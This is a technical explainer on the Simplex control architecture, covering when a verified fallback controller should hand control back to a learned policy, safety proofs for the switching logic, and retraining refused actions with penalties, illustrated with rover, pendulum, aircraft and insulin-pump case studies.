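# Returning control to a high-performance learned policy after a safety correction

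## Background: the safety takeover and the problem of giving control back

A learned controller can run a robot, a vehicle or an insulin pump better than a hand-written one but occasionally propose a harmful action. To prevent the harm while keeping the performance, engineers often pair it with a simpler controller and add a component that decides at every step which of the two acts, an arrangement known as the Simplex architecture. Most accounts of it focus on the moment when the simpler controller takes over. The conditions under which the learned controller should regain control, and the repairs needed first, are less settled.

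### The parts of a Simplex system

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes three components around a plant, the physical system under control. The *performance controller* normally acts. It may contain neural networks and has not been proven safe. The *fallback controller* is simple enough for its designers to verify. The *switch* monitors the performance controller and gives control to the fallback when the plant is about to leave the states that the fallback can handle. This transfer is a *takeover*, the transfer back is a *return*, and the test that must be met before a return is the *return condition*. Other researchers call the performance controller an advanced, complex or neural controller, the fallback a baseline, safe or high-assurance controller, and the switch a decision module or safety monitor.

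*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, gives three reasons why it may be infeasible to verify the performance controller and do without the rest of the architecture: the controller may be too complex, it may adapt while it runs, or there may be no accurate model of it to analyse. Adaptation matters most for what follows, because a proof about a controller does not apply to the version that engineers retrain after a mistake.

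The definitions use the notation of *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The *state* s is a list of numbers that describes the plant at one moment, such as its position, heading, speed and sensor readings. An *action* a is a command to the plant for one time step, and a function f gives the next state, s′ = f(s, a). A *policy* maps states to actions, and a learned controller is a policy whose parameters come from training. Phan and colleagues train their controllers with reinforcement learning, in which each action receives a number called the *reward*. The algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of future rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight.

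Let U be the set of unsafe states and β the fallback's policy. The *recoverable region* R is the largest set of states that contains no state from U and that the fallback never leaves, that is, f(s, β(s)) ∈ R for every s in R. A plant that starts in R and stays under the fallback therefore remains safe indefinitely. Yang and colleagues explain that the time horizon has to be unlimited because, in general, nobody can bound how long the fallback will need to overcome the plant's momentum towards danger.

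An *unrecoverable action* is one for which f(s, a) lies outside R. It may cause no damage in the step when the plant carries it out, but it puts the plant in a state from which the fallback is no longer guaranteed to recover it. R depends on the fallback as well as the plant, so a more capable fallback has a larger R. The switch must block every unrecoverable action, but in practice it often blocks some recoverable ones too, which is allowed, because R is hard to compute exactly.

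### A rover that can brake

Phan and colleagues simulate a small rover that crosses a field of round obstacles to reach a target. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s and its maximum deceleration is 1.6 m/s². The simplest fallback is to brake as hard as the rover can. From speed v, with deceleration a, the rover stops in a distance of v²/(2a), which at top speed is 0.64/3.2 = 0.2 m.

That fallback is safe only while the nearest obstacle is farther away than the braking distance plus a margin. Phan and colleagues want the rover to stop at least 0.2 m short of any obstacle, and they add 0.01 m because an obstacle may protrude slightly into the blind spot between two of the rover's 32 distance sensors. At top speed, a state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away. At half speed, the braking distance falls to 0.05 m and the required distance to the obstacle falls to 0.26 m.

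Suppose the rover is heading at top speed for an obstacle 0.45 m away, which is a recoverable state, and the performance controller proposes holding that speed. The rover would cover 0.08 m in the next 0.1 s control step, leaving the obstacle 0.37 m away. This is below the 0.41 m threshold, so the switch rejects the action, although a collision is still more than half a second away. The fallback brakes, and the rover stops 0.25 m from the obstacle.

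A stationary rover needs only 0.21 m of clearance, so its state is recoverable, and it would remain so after a gentle push forwards. A switch that used only the takeover test would therefore return control immediately to the same policy, with the rover still in front of the same obstacle. To prevent this, the fallback in the full case study does more than brake. It turns the rover to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives away, and the performance controller regains control only when the clearance reaches 0.81 m, about twice the takeover distance at top speed.

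### Why the early designs had no way back

Simplex was originally meant to make industrial software easier to upgrade safely, not to safeguard learned controllers. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories and defence systems whose owners kept outdated software because they were afraid to change it. In one anecdote, a line manager turns down a process improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars, and the technician who wrote the code had left the company. The standard remedy of the time, running several identical computers and taking a majority vote, made upgrades no easier. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the rest outvoted them and the improvement had no effect,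 while if they upgraded the majority and the new code had a bug, the system failed.

Simplex let the old and new software differ, provided that both respected the same safety limits. It replaced a software unit in four stages. The system created the new unit, fed it live input and monitored its output without using it, waited for that output to settle, and then turned the old unit off and the new one on. The monitoring stage is a forerunner of what is now called *shadow mode*, in which the performance controller computes what it would do while the fallback drives the plant. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues had a computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software. They report that such changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues,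 1998) applied the design to a plasma deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing.

A one-way takeover makes sense for software upgrades. If the new software misbehaves, it has a bug, and the old software carries on as before while a programmer looks for the bug and tries again. According to Phan and colleagues, the performance controller in that 1998 paper, and in a 1999 case study of the inverted pendulum, stays disabled after an unrecoverable action "until it is manually re-enabled". Nobody wrote down a return condition, probably because the method began with upgrades, where a person inspected the software and decided whether to re-enable it.

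The one-way takeover persisted beyond this setting. At each step, the switching algorithm of Yang and colleagues either continues with the performance controller or switches to the fallback, and it has no branch for switching back. An early exception was *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions* (Ferreira and Krogh, 1998), which chose the controller afresh in every control period using neural network estimates of stability and performance, and tested this rule within Simplex on the level control of a submerged vessel. Such a rule permits return without treating it as a separate decision. But when Phan and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2019, they cited only three earlier papers on switching back, two of which mentioned it only briefly.

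Returning control has since become a more common part of the design. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built the architecture on real hardware for a pendulum and a wheeled rover. Their safety monitor gives control back to the neural controller "whenever it is deemed safe", and the designer of each application decides what counts as safe. Nesti and colleagues also warn that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable if the designer handles the switching badly. Researchers still propose Simplex for new systems. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose it as the runtime safety layer for vehicles, drones and robots that incorporate large pretrained models of language, vision and action.

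### What a one-way takeover costs

Crenshaw's 2008 thesis, which Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. After a one-way takeover, the system keeps the safety but loses those features.

The harm from staying on the fallback depends on what the fallback does. In *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, by Kloos and Majumdar, the fallback is the old controller, which did the job before, so staying on it may degrade performance. A rover whose fallback only brakes will stop and never reach its target. Staying on the fallback can even be unsafe, as with the artificial pancreas, another of the case studies in Phan and colleagues. No later action can take back an overdose of insulin, so the fallback there switches the pump off to guard against dangerously low blood sugar. But a patient with type 1 diabetes cannot do without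 insulin for long. Leaving the pump off would therefore create a different hazard, because the fallback is safe only with respect to the hazard that its designers wrote into the specification.

Takeovers are also common enough for the loss to matter. Even after five million training steps, the rover's performance controller triggered a takeover in 456 of 10,000 runs. Some takeovers are also unnecessary. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that verification tools overestimate the set of states a plant may reach, and the errors accumulate, so the region they certify as recoverable is smaller than the true one. The switch then rejects some harmless actions, and if control is never returned, each false alarm loses as much performance as a real danger would.

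A fallback that may have to finish the mission must also be good at the mission, which makes it more complicated and harder to verify. According to Phan and colleagues, one benefit of returning control is that the fallback can stay simple and deal mainly with safety.

### Three things called correction

Writers use "correction" for three interventions that differ in what they have changed by the time the performance controller acts again.

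In an *override*, a filter between the performance controller and the plant replaces a single rejected action with a safe one, and the performance controller acts as before at the next step. Shields, which are filters derived from a formal safety specification, work this way, as do methods that change the proposed action only as much as safety requires. No other controller takes over for an extended period, so there is no need to decide when to return control. An override alone also doesn't update the policy, so the policy will propose the same action in the same state.

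*Retraining* changes the policy. In Phan and colleagues' design, a separate module updates the neural network while the fallback drives, using a reward that penalises unrecoverable actions. The aim is a controller that triggers fewer takeovers. Retraining does not change the plant's current state, so an improved policy may still be given control of a rover boxed in between two obstacles.

In a *temporary handover*, the fallback, or another policy trained for safety, runs the plant for many steps and brings it to a better state. Control then goes back to the original policy, which hasn't changed. Phan and colleagues also ran their rover with return enabled and retraining disabled. It stayed out of unrecoverable states, as designed, but nothing in this setup makes the next takeover less likely, because the controller still has the same faults.

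All this assumes that the performance controller was at fault. Maderbacher and colleagues instead suspect that the refused action may have been recoverable. After refusing an action, their system gives control to the fallback and examines the states the action would have led to. If it can prove that the fallback is safe from those states, it adds them to the recoverable region, and the switch will allow the same action next time. If the proof fails, the system tries to construct a patch for the fallback, a short sequence of commands that steers the plant back into the known region. Neither step changes the learned controller. Before retraining the policy after a takeover, an engineer should therefore check whether the action was really unrecoverable, because retraining may otherwise teach the policy to avoid states that were never dangerous.

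The fallback can also be a learned policy. Classic Simplex requires its designers to prove before deployment that the fallback is safe. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021; CPS means cyber-physical systems) replaces that proof with run-time checks, so the fallback can be a neural network. Training a policy for safety does not prove that it is safe. Without a proof, designers do not know the recoverable region in advance, so the switch must establish at run time that the system can still reach safety.

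### The order of the work

Giving control back involves six tasks, and their order matters. The first must be to provide an argument that the plant will stay safe after the return even if the performance controller errs again. Phan and colleagues base this argument on a switch that keeps checking every action, so the choice of return condition does not affect safety in their design. Without such an argument, safety would depend entirely on the quality of the retraining, which nobody can certify.

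The next step is to retrain the policy on data that show what it did wrong or what it should have done instead. The retrained policy then needs testing, because it may have learned a new mistake while correcting the old one, or become too cautious to be worth using. Choosing the condition for returning control is useful only after this testing. That condition depends on how far the plant's current state is from the boundary of the recoverable region and whether the policy would trigger another takeover within the next few steps.

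If the return condition is only barely met, it can fail a moment later, and control then switches back and forth between the two controllers. Engineers counter this with *hysteresis*, a stricter threshold for return than for takeover, or with a minimum *dwell time*, a period each controller must stay in charge before the next switch. In early designs that required someone to re-enable the performance controller by hand, that person approved each return. A rover that chooses an action ten times a second cannot wait for a person to approve each return, but someone still has to decide whether a newly retrained policy may take part in the switching.

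## Establish what keeps the system safe after control returns

Phan and colleagues designed the switching logic of their Neural Simplex Architecture to keep the plant safe even if the policy repeats its mistake one step after regaining control. They described the logic in 2019 and kept it unchanged in the 2020 conference version.

### The switching logic

The switch uses two tests. The *takeover test*, written here as takeover(s, a), depends on the current state s and the action a that the performance controller proposes. It must be true whenever f(s, a) lies outside the recoverable region R. The return condition, return(s), depends on the state alone. At each step the switch decides which controller is in charge:

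- If the performance controller was in charge at the previous step and takeover(s, a) is true, the fallback takes charge.
- If the fallback was in charge and return(s) is true, the performance controller takes charge.
- Otherwise nothing changes.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to compute the takeover test. If the model of the plant is deterministic, the switch can simulate one step with the proposed action and check whether the result lies in R, as the rover's switch does. If the model allows several outcomes, the switch has to compute every state reachable in one step and reject the action if any falls outside R. The third method requires the least computation and does not use the proposed action. The designer shrinks R by the maximum distance the state can move in one step, and the fallback takes over as soon as the state leaves the smaller region.

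Under these rules, the switch does not apply the takeover test to the performance controller's action in the step when return(s) becomes true. Phan and colleagues therefore require that return(s) be true only in states where takeover(s, a) is false for every possible action. The rover meets this requirement because its return condition requires a clearance of 0.81 m and it can cover at most 0.08 m in a step. No action can bring the clearance below 0.73 m, and the rover needs only 0.41 m even at top speed.

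In Phan and colleagues' pendulum and pancreas studies, however, the return condition simulates the policy's own next steps, so it tests only actions the policy would choose. That is enough if the policy always gives the same action in the same state, because the plant then carries out the first simulated action. But Phan and colleagues also allow policies that choose actions at random, in which case the plant may carry out a different action from the one the switch tested. A simple fix is to apply the takeover test to the actual action in the return step too and keep the fallback in charge if the action fails, which makes any return condition safe.

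### The proof

The proof is an induction over time steps. Suppose that the plant starts in R, and that its state s at some later step still lies in R. What happens next depends on who acts:

- If the fallback acts, the next state is f(s, β(s)), which lies in R by the definition of R. This holds whether the fallback has just taken over or has been driving for an hour.
- If the performance controller acts after passing the takeover test, takeover(s, a) is false, so f(s, a) lies in R.
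- If the performance controller acts in the return step, return(s) is true, so takeover(s, a) is false for every action, and f(s, a) again lies in R.

The next state is therefore in R in every case, and so are all later ones. Since R contains no unsafe state, the plant stays safe.

This proof doesn't depend on how good the policy is, how long the fallback drove or whether the retraining worked. The fallback keeps the state in R until control returns, and the return condition plays no part in that. Phan and colleagues can therefore write that the choice of return condition "does not affect safety", which holds as long as the condition meets their requirement.

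The definition of R covers only the braking part of the rover's fallback. Nobody has proved that the drive afterwards, on a new heading, is safe, so the fallback applies the takeover test to itself after every step and starts braking again if the test is true.

### Where the assumptions fail

When control can return to the learned policy, the system relies on the takeover test for the rest of its working life, whereas with a one-way takeover it relies on the test only until the first rejected action. Any weakness in the test therefore has more opportunities to cause harm. The rover can violate each of the proof's five assumptions.

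**The switch tests the first action after return.** Suppose a designer returns control after a fixed two seconds, without checking Phan and colleagues' requirement. The rover is in a recoverable state, standing 0.22 m from an obstacle, and the policy's first action is full acceleration towards the obstacle. After one step the rover has moved 0.008 m and reached 0.16 m/s. The switch then applies full braking, and the rover travels another 0.008 m before stopping 0.204 m from the obstacle, closer than the 0.21 m limit allows. The violation is only 6 mm, but the rover has left R, so the proof no longer holds.

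**The plant model must be accurate.** If wet grass halves the rover's deceleration, its braking distance from top speed doubles to 0.4 m, so a takeover at 0.41 m leaves it 1 cm from the obstacle. Phan and colleagues note that the artificial pancreas policy may also perform badly when the patient's physiology differs from the model used in training. The switch simulates a patient to decide which doses are recoverable, so if it uses the same model, its test may be wrong for the same patients the policy treats worst.

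**The measured state is correct.** Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state, and acknowledge that reconstructing missing parts from past data is error-prone. When one of the rover's sensors detects nothing, it gives its maximum reading of 2 m, so an undetected pane of glass produces the same reading as open ground. The rover then passes both tests even though the glass is in front of it. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem in vehicles, where later reasoning can be formally correct about a wrong world model if the perception system omits a pedestrian. Adding a second sensor of the same kind would probably not help, since it would miss the same glass. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception, based on the principle that different algorithms or kinds of sensor are less likely to fail together.

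**The switch is fast enough.** A rover that starts braking one step late at top speed travels another 0.08 m, so a takeover at 0.41 m leaves it 0.13 m from the obstacle instead of 0.21 m. This risk depends on how the worst-case computing time, rather than the average, compares with the control period. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured a switch that took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, which was still less than a tenth of their control period. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for safe robots, accounts for the delay in its switching test, which runs once per fixed period and considers every state that the plant could reach under any controller. According to Phan and colleagues, its test for return covers the next two periods, which makes it more cautious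 than a test that takes the policy's behaviour into account.

**The fallback's proof covers present conditions.** The rover's proof assumes that obstacles stand still. A cyclist riding towards the rover can still hit it even if its sensors are accurate, it switches to the fallback on time, and it brakes as designed.

A stricter return condition may lower the risk of these failures by reducing how often the rover gets near the boundary, but only a change to the takeover test can restore the guarantee. On the wet grass, the rover actually needs 0.61 m of clearance at top speed. Returning control at 0.81 m satisfies that, but the policy may then drive on until the takeover test stops it at 0.41 m, which is too late.

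### Margins for model error

The obvious change is to compute the takeover test for the worst plant that the designer considers possible. If the rover may have only half its normal deceleration, its switch should take over at 0.61 m. This reduces performance on dry ground. The rover is 0.2 m wide and its switch uses the smallest reading in any direction, so with the original threshold the performance controller can pass between two obstacles at top speed if the gap is at least 1.02 m wide. With the larger threshold, the rover has to slow down for any gap narrower than 1.42 m.

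A margin also protects only against errors within the assumed bound. Designers often estimate that bound from tests, for instance by using the longest braking distance they have observed. Zheng and colleagues caution that calibrating a threshold this way does not make it a formal guarantee.

A fixed safety margin is restrictive largely because it must cover every situation at once. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combines analysis before deployment with a calculation that runs during operation and finds which states the plant could reach from its current one. For a pendulum with limited motor force, this more than doubled the region in which safety could be verified compared with an earlier method. The calculation ran on small embedded processors, but it uses computing time in every period. Jäger and colleagues instead do the demanding analysis in advance. They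 divide the possible operating conditions into parts, certify a safe region for each, and let the switch assemble the region that fits the current conditions. They tested this approach on a physical robot whose performance controller had learned by imitation. Engineers must certify many regions during design, and any condition they leave out has no certificate.

### Fallbacks that tolerate damage

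Margins become very large if they must allow for a plant that breaks while running. Phan and colleagues left deviations from the model to future work and pointed to L1Simplex, a design from 2013. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extended L1Simplex. It models the plant as ẋ = Ax + Bu + f_k(x, t), where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the command. The matrices A and B are known, but the function f_k is unknown and may change with each physical failure, as when a damaged wheel adds friction.

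A monitor estimates f_k by comparing the plant's motion with what the known part of the equation predicts, and a filter smooths the estimate. If the smoothed estimate exceeds the largest value a healthy plant could produce, the fallback takes over, even when the state is far from danger. In one version of the design, the fallback's command is u = Kx − σ̂, where Kx is the command for an ideal, undamaged plant and σ̂ is the monitor's estimate. Subtracting σ̂ cancels most of the disturbance.

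Wang and colleagues prove that the damaged plant then stays within a distance ε of the ideal plant's path. They take a region Φ that the ideal plant never leaves and shrink it by ε to get a region S. If the takeover happens inside S, the ideal plant stays in S and the damaged plant stays in Φ, which contains only safe states. The induction therefore still works after damage, with S as the boundary for takeover.

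In 5,000 simulations of an aircraft's pitch control, with a physical failure injected at varying moments, the monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of runs. It can miss a disturbance that oscillates too fast for the filter to pass. The takeover then happens only when the state reaches the boundary of S, which is still safe but makes the recovery longer.

This requires strong prior knowledge. Wang and colleagues assume known bounds on f_k for every failure, a minimum time between failures, and no sensor or actuator failures, so the pane of glass remains a problem. If ε is too large, S is empty and there is no safe moment for takeover. A faster filter and stronger feedback reduce ε, but they can also make the controlled plant less robust or shrink S in another way. Wang and colleagues recover some of the lost space by using several fallbacks, each with its own region, and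 choosing one whose region contains the current state.

RSimplex also has no rule for return, and its procedure ends with the fallback in charge. A return condition based on the monitor alone could restore a controller designed for an undamaged cart while the wheel is still damaged. In Wang and colleagues' pendulum equations, the extra friction is proportional to the cart's speed, so the monitor's estimate should return to normal once the fallback has brought the cart to rest.

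### Checking command sequences at run time

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how run-time checks can replace the advance proof of the fallback. At each step, the performance controller proposes one command, and the fallback adds more commands meant to bring the plant to safety. The switch then simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning the plant stays in allowed states throughout and would remain in them if the last command were repeated forever.

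If the switch accepts the new sequence, it stores that sequence and sends the first command to the plant. If it rejects the sequence, or the check takes too long, it sends the next command from the sequence it stored earlier. The induction now applies to the stored sequence. The initial sequence is permanently safe, and the switch replaces a stored sequence only with another permanently safe one, so a safe plan always exists even if both controllers are faulty. Control returns automatically as soon as a new sequence passes, with no separate return condition, and nothing in the design prevents control from alternating rapidly.

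Mehmood and colleagues tested this with 12 simulated robots that had to cross a circle while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The switch rejected the proposed sequence ten times, but all the robots still reached their targets and never came closer than 1.724 units. In a second study, neural networks steered F-16 aircraft away from each other. Without the run-time check, the networks let two of three aircraft come within 175 feet of each other, although the usual safety limit is 500 feet. With the check and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. The checked system also interfered less with the intended flight paths. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the checked system let them come as close as 1,600 feet and fly more directly.

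This approach still needs an accurate model, because the switch simulates the plant to evaluate each sequence. If the model includes uncertainty, the switch must check every possible outcome, and that set grows with the length of the sequence because the stored commands do not react to disturbances.

It also needs much more computation at run time. For seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues computed the possible outcomes in about 2 ms on a laptop. Their aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, and the controllers chose a new action every two seconds. If one processor simulated 15 aircraft in turn at that speed, it could look only about seven seconds ahead for each aircraft in those two seconds. That is short, because the check requires the aircraft to have been moving apart for several seconds by the end of the sequence. Jäger and colleagues warn of missed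 deadlines on embedded computers. If a check overruns, the stored sequence keeps the plant safe as long as the switch aborts the check in time, but the performance controller loses control each time.

Finally, the designer has to find commands that keep the system safe indefinitely. A car can pull over and stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so Mehmood and colleagues have their simulated aircraft fly in circles that do not intersect. This is permanently safe in the simulation, but a real aircraft would eventually run out of fuel.

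### Safety without progress

None of these proofs shows that the system will perform its task. Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone is trivial to achieve, since a switch that rejects every new sequence is safe. They therefore also prove that the performance controller always stays in control, provided that it never proposes an unrecoverable command, the fallback finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the switch accepts every safe sequence. Few learned controllers will meet these conditions.

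The rover can also fail without any takeover. When Phan and colleagues tested its initial policy on 1,000 starting positions, 35 runs ended after 500 steps without the rover reaching its target or needing the fallback. The proof also does not establish stability. It shows that the plant stays in R, but the plant can oscillate there indefinitely, and the switching itself can cause oscillation.

The proof also holds for a policy that proposes the same unrecoverable action every time it regains control. Each time, the switch would reject the action and the fallback would drive the rover away, possibly until the battery ran out.

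## Retrain the controller on the actions that were refused

Retraining is meant to stop the policy from proposing the same unrecoverable action every time it regains control. But the switch blocks that action before the plant can carry it out, so ordinary training data don't show what it would have done. Phan and colleagues supply the missing data in shadow mode, using a module that simulates where each proposal would have led.

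### One step of retraining

The module repeats these steps for as long as the fallback is in charge:

1. The fallback sends its action β(s) to the plant.
2. The performance controller, whose current parameters are θ, proposes an action a = π_θ(s) for the same state. The plant ignores it.
3. The module simulates the plant for one time step with the proposed action, which gives s′ = f(s, a).
4. The module computes a reward r and puts the sample (s, a, s′, r) into the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience from which the policy learns.
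5. The reinforcement-learning algorithm updates θ.

The reward depends on the takeover test:

- r(s, a, s′) = r_unrecov if takeover(s, a) is true
- r(s, a, s′) = r_perf(s, a, s′) otherwise

Here r_unrecov is a negative number, the penalty, and r_perf is the normal reward for doing the task well. The update rule for the parameters at step t is:

- θ_t = RL(θ_{t−1}, (s, a, s′, r)) if the fallback is in charge
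- θ_t = θ_{t−1} otherwise

RL stands for whichever learning algorithm the designer chooses. The action that caused the takeover also goes into the buffer, as soon as the switch refuses it.

For the rover, the penalty is −20,000. The reward is 10,000 for reaching the target and −1 − 20d for any other step, where d is the distance to the target in metres. Suppose the rover is again heading at top speed for an obstacle 0.45 m away, with the target 3 m away. The proposal to hold that speed gets −20,000, while a recoverable action such as full braking gets about −61.

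Phan and colleagues use DDPG, an algorithm that trains two neural networks, the policy and a *critic*. The critic estimates q(s, a), the sum of discounted future rewards after taking action a in state s. Training moves this estimate towards r + γq(s′, π(s′)), where the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. It then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. A sample with a reward of −20,000 therefore lowers the estimate for the refused action. Because the critic is a neural network, the sample also lowers the estimates for similar actions in similar states, so a mistake at one obstacle can change how the policy behaves at another.

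DDPG suits shadow mode because it can learn from samples that do not form a continuous path. Shadow-mode samples cannot form one because the fallback takes the plant to a different state from the simulated s′.

### What goes into the buffer

Phan and colleagues tried several variants of this procedure. Retraining can start with an empty buffer or with the one left over from initial training. They found that the policy changed more steadily when they kept the old buffer, because new samples replace the old ones only gradually. Keeping the old buffer also lets updates begin at once, without waiting for enough new samples.

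The old samples may not last, however. The rover's buffer holds one million samples, and a run takes roughly 140 steps, so the 10,000 runs in the rover study would produce about 1.4 million new ones. If the buffer discards the oldest samples first, none from initial training will remain by the end. *FAITH* (2026), a method for learning a safety filter alongside a policy, retains earlier unsafe and near-boundary samples so that the filter does not forget them as the policy changes. An engineer who retrains a controller over months could likewise reserve part of the buffer for such samples.

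A designer can also add random noise to the proposed action. Phan and colleagues add it only to the samples, never to the commands the performance controller sends while it is in control, because carrying out noisy commands would make the plant perform worse. The buffer then also contains actions on either side of the one the policy would have chosen, which helps the critic learn which direction is better.

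The module can also collect samples all the time or only during takeovers. Phan and colleagues got more benefit from collecting at every step. Adding noise also helped, and they attribute both gains to more varied samples. They still update the policy only while the fallback is in control. This helps anyone who has to approve the policy, because its parameters stay fixed from the moment it regains control until the next takeover.

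None of these samples contains the fallback's action. Training the policy on the fallback's actions would teach it to imitate the fallback and would probably reduce its performance.

### The pendulum comparison

Phan and colleagues tested whether penalising refused actions during training helps, using an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on a motorised cart. The cart must stay within 1 m of the centre and below 1 m/s, and the rod must stay within 15 degrees of upright. They trained policies from scratch for one million steps with DDPG and a second algorithm, TRPO.

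Phan and colleagues compared ways of handling an unrecoverable action proposed during training. In one, the fallback's action replaced the proposal, the algorithm learned from the replacement, and the run continued. A variant replaced the proposal with a random recoverable action instead. In the method they favour, the algorithm learned from the refused action and its penalty, and the run then ended safely without adding the fallback's actions to the data. They tested every policy from the same 1,000 random starting states. Each test ran for up to 500 steps but stopped at the first unrecoverable action.

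| Action the algorithm learned from | Test runs with an unrecoverable action | Average return, DDPG | Average return, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fallback's action | 1,000 of 1,000 | 61.5 | 112.5 |
| A random recoverable action | 1,000 of 1,000 | 5.9 | 183.4 |
| The refused action, penalised | 0 of 1,000 | 4,596 | 4,604 |

With DDPG, most of the 75-fold difference in return comes from stopping the test early. The policy trained on the fallback's actions lasted 14.6 steps on average before its test run ended, against 500 for the policy trained with penalties. It earned 4.2 points per step, against 9.2. In use, the switch would have refused the action that ended the run, the fallback would have taken over, and the run would have continued. The test measures how often each policy would need the fallback, but not how well the whole system would perform with it.

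The two training methods differ in whether a refused action ends the run, as well as in which action is stored. Phan and colleagues describe the penalty as a negative reward, but the reward function in their appendix gives a refused action zero and ends the run. All other steps earn up to 10 points, so the penalty is the loss of everything the policy could still have earned. The runs with replacement had no such loss. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of storing the refused action from the effect of ending the run. An engineer who copies this reward function should also mark each refused action as the end of a run. Otherwise, the algorithm adds an estimate of future rewards to the zero, based on a state beyond the boundary, where the plant has never been.

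Some of the published figures are also wrong. For the TRPO policy trained with random replacements, Phan and colleagues report an average return of 183.4 and an average length of 1.93 steps, but these can't both be right at 10 points per step. The failure counts do not depend on these figures, but the lengths in that experiment are unusable.

This comparison concerns initial training, but Phan and colleagues also tested retraining on the pendulum. They deliberately undertrained a policy and ran it with the switch and the fallback from 2,000 starting states. The fallback took over in 28 of these runs, only one of them in the second thousand, and the module made 4,477 updates in total. Tested alone from 1,000 starting states, the original policy proposed an unrecoverable action in 976 runs and the retrained one in none. This is better evidence for shadow-mode retraining, but Phan and colleagues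 acknowledge that many learning algorithms can already handle the pendulum. They also report improvements on the rover and the artificial pancreas.

An independent benchmark supports the choice of sample. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared several ways of recording a corrected action in two test environments, and recording the policy's original proposal with a penalty for the correction worked best. Recording the safe action instead helped when the filter moved the proposal to the nearest safe action, but made training worse when the filter replaced the proposal outright, as a fallback does. This is probably because an outright replacement is often an action the policy would never have chosen.

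### Why a filter hides mistakes from the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains why a policy may learn little from a filter that corrects its actions without penalizing it. The paper studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe actions have the same replacement, so they lead to the same next state and reward, an effect the paper calls *action aliasing*. A perfectly trained critic would value all these actions equally. The policy improves by following the slope of the critic's estimates, and equal values leave no slope from these actions back to the safe ones. An imperfect critic may still have one, so the problem can be milder in practice than in theory.

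Aliasing should be worse with a fallback than with a filter that picks the nearest safe action. The filter still gives unsafe actions in different directions different replacements, while a fallback gives every refused action in a state the same outcome. For example, if the rover is heading towards an obstacle 0.45 m away, the switch refuses both holding top speed and slowing down very slightly, and the rover brakes in either case.

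Phan and colleagues' penalty is the same for all refused actions. The critic can learn that there is a boundary between accepted and refused actions, but its estimates may have little slope to follow far beyond that boundary. A common alternative is a penalty of w‖a − a_safe‖², which grows with the square of the distance between the proposed action and the safe one. The designer chooses the weight w. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports its best results with this kind of penalty, in experiments with small quadrotors. Because the critic adds up future rewards, the penalty also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead towards a correction.

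This formula does not carry over directly to a Simplex system. The rover's fallback brakes with full force even when slightly less would do, so the distance between the proposed action and the fallback's is a poor measure of danger, and penalising it would push the policy towards imitating the fallback. A designer could instead scale the penalty by how far the simulated state lies outside the recoverable region R. For example, if the rover proposes to hold its speed at 0.45 m, it would end up 4 cm too close, and the penalty would be based on those 4 cm.

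### Does the policy come to depend on the filter?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced shields to reinforcement learning, described two ways to treat a refused action. The algorithm can punish it or give it the reward that the substitute earned. With the substitute's reward, the best policy may well include unsafe proposals, since the shield always replaces them with safe actions. Punishment discourages such proposals but does not guarantee that they disappear. The shield therefore has to stay on after training in both cases.

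Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured how often policies become dependent. They trained 880 policies and tested them with and without the safety filter. Their answer to whether policies come to depend on it was "sometimes", and it varied with the random numbers used in training. The following results are for filters that switch to a fallback:

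| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Spacecraft docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Spacecraft docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the 2D task, the penalty reduced dependence on the filter but also lowered the success rate with the filter on. In the 3D task, it reduced dependence and raised that success rate.

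Phan and colleagues found 1,000 failures in 1,000 runs, but Hamilton and colleagues trained pendulum policies under a filter with no penalty, and those policies performed well without the filter. Their pendulum was easier, with no cart and its lean limited to one radian (about 57 degrees), and their algorithm stored the proposed action instead of the fallback's. So Phan and colleagues' result is probably an extreme case. Hamilton and colleagues leave shadow-mode retraining to future work, so their study does not show how it compares.

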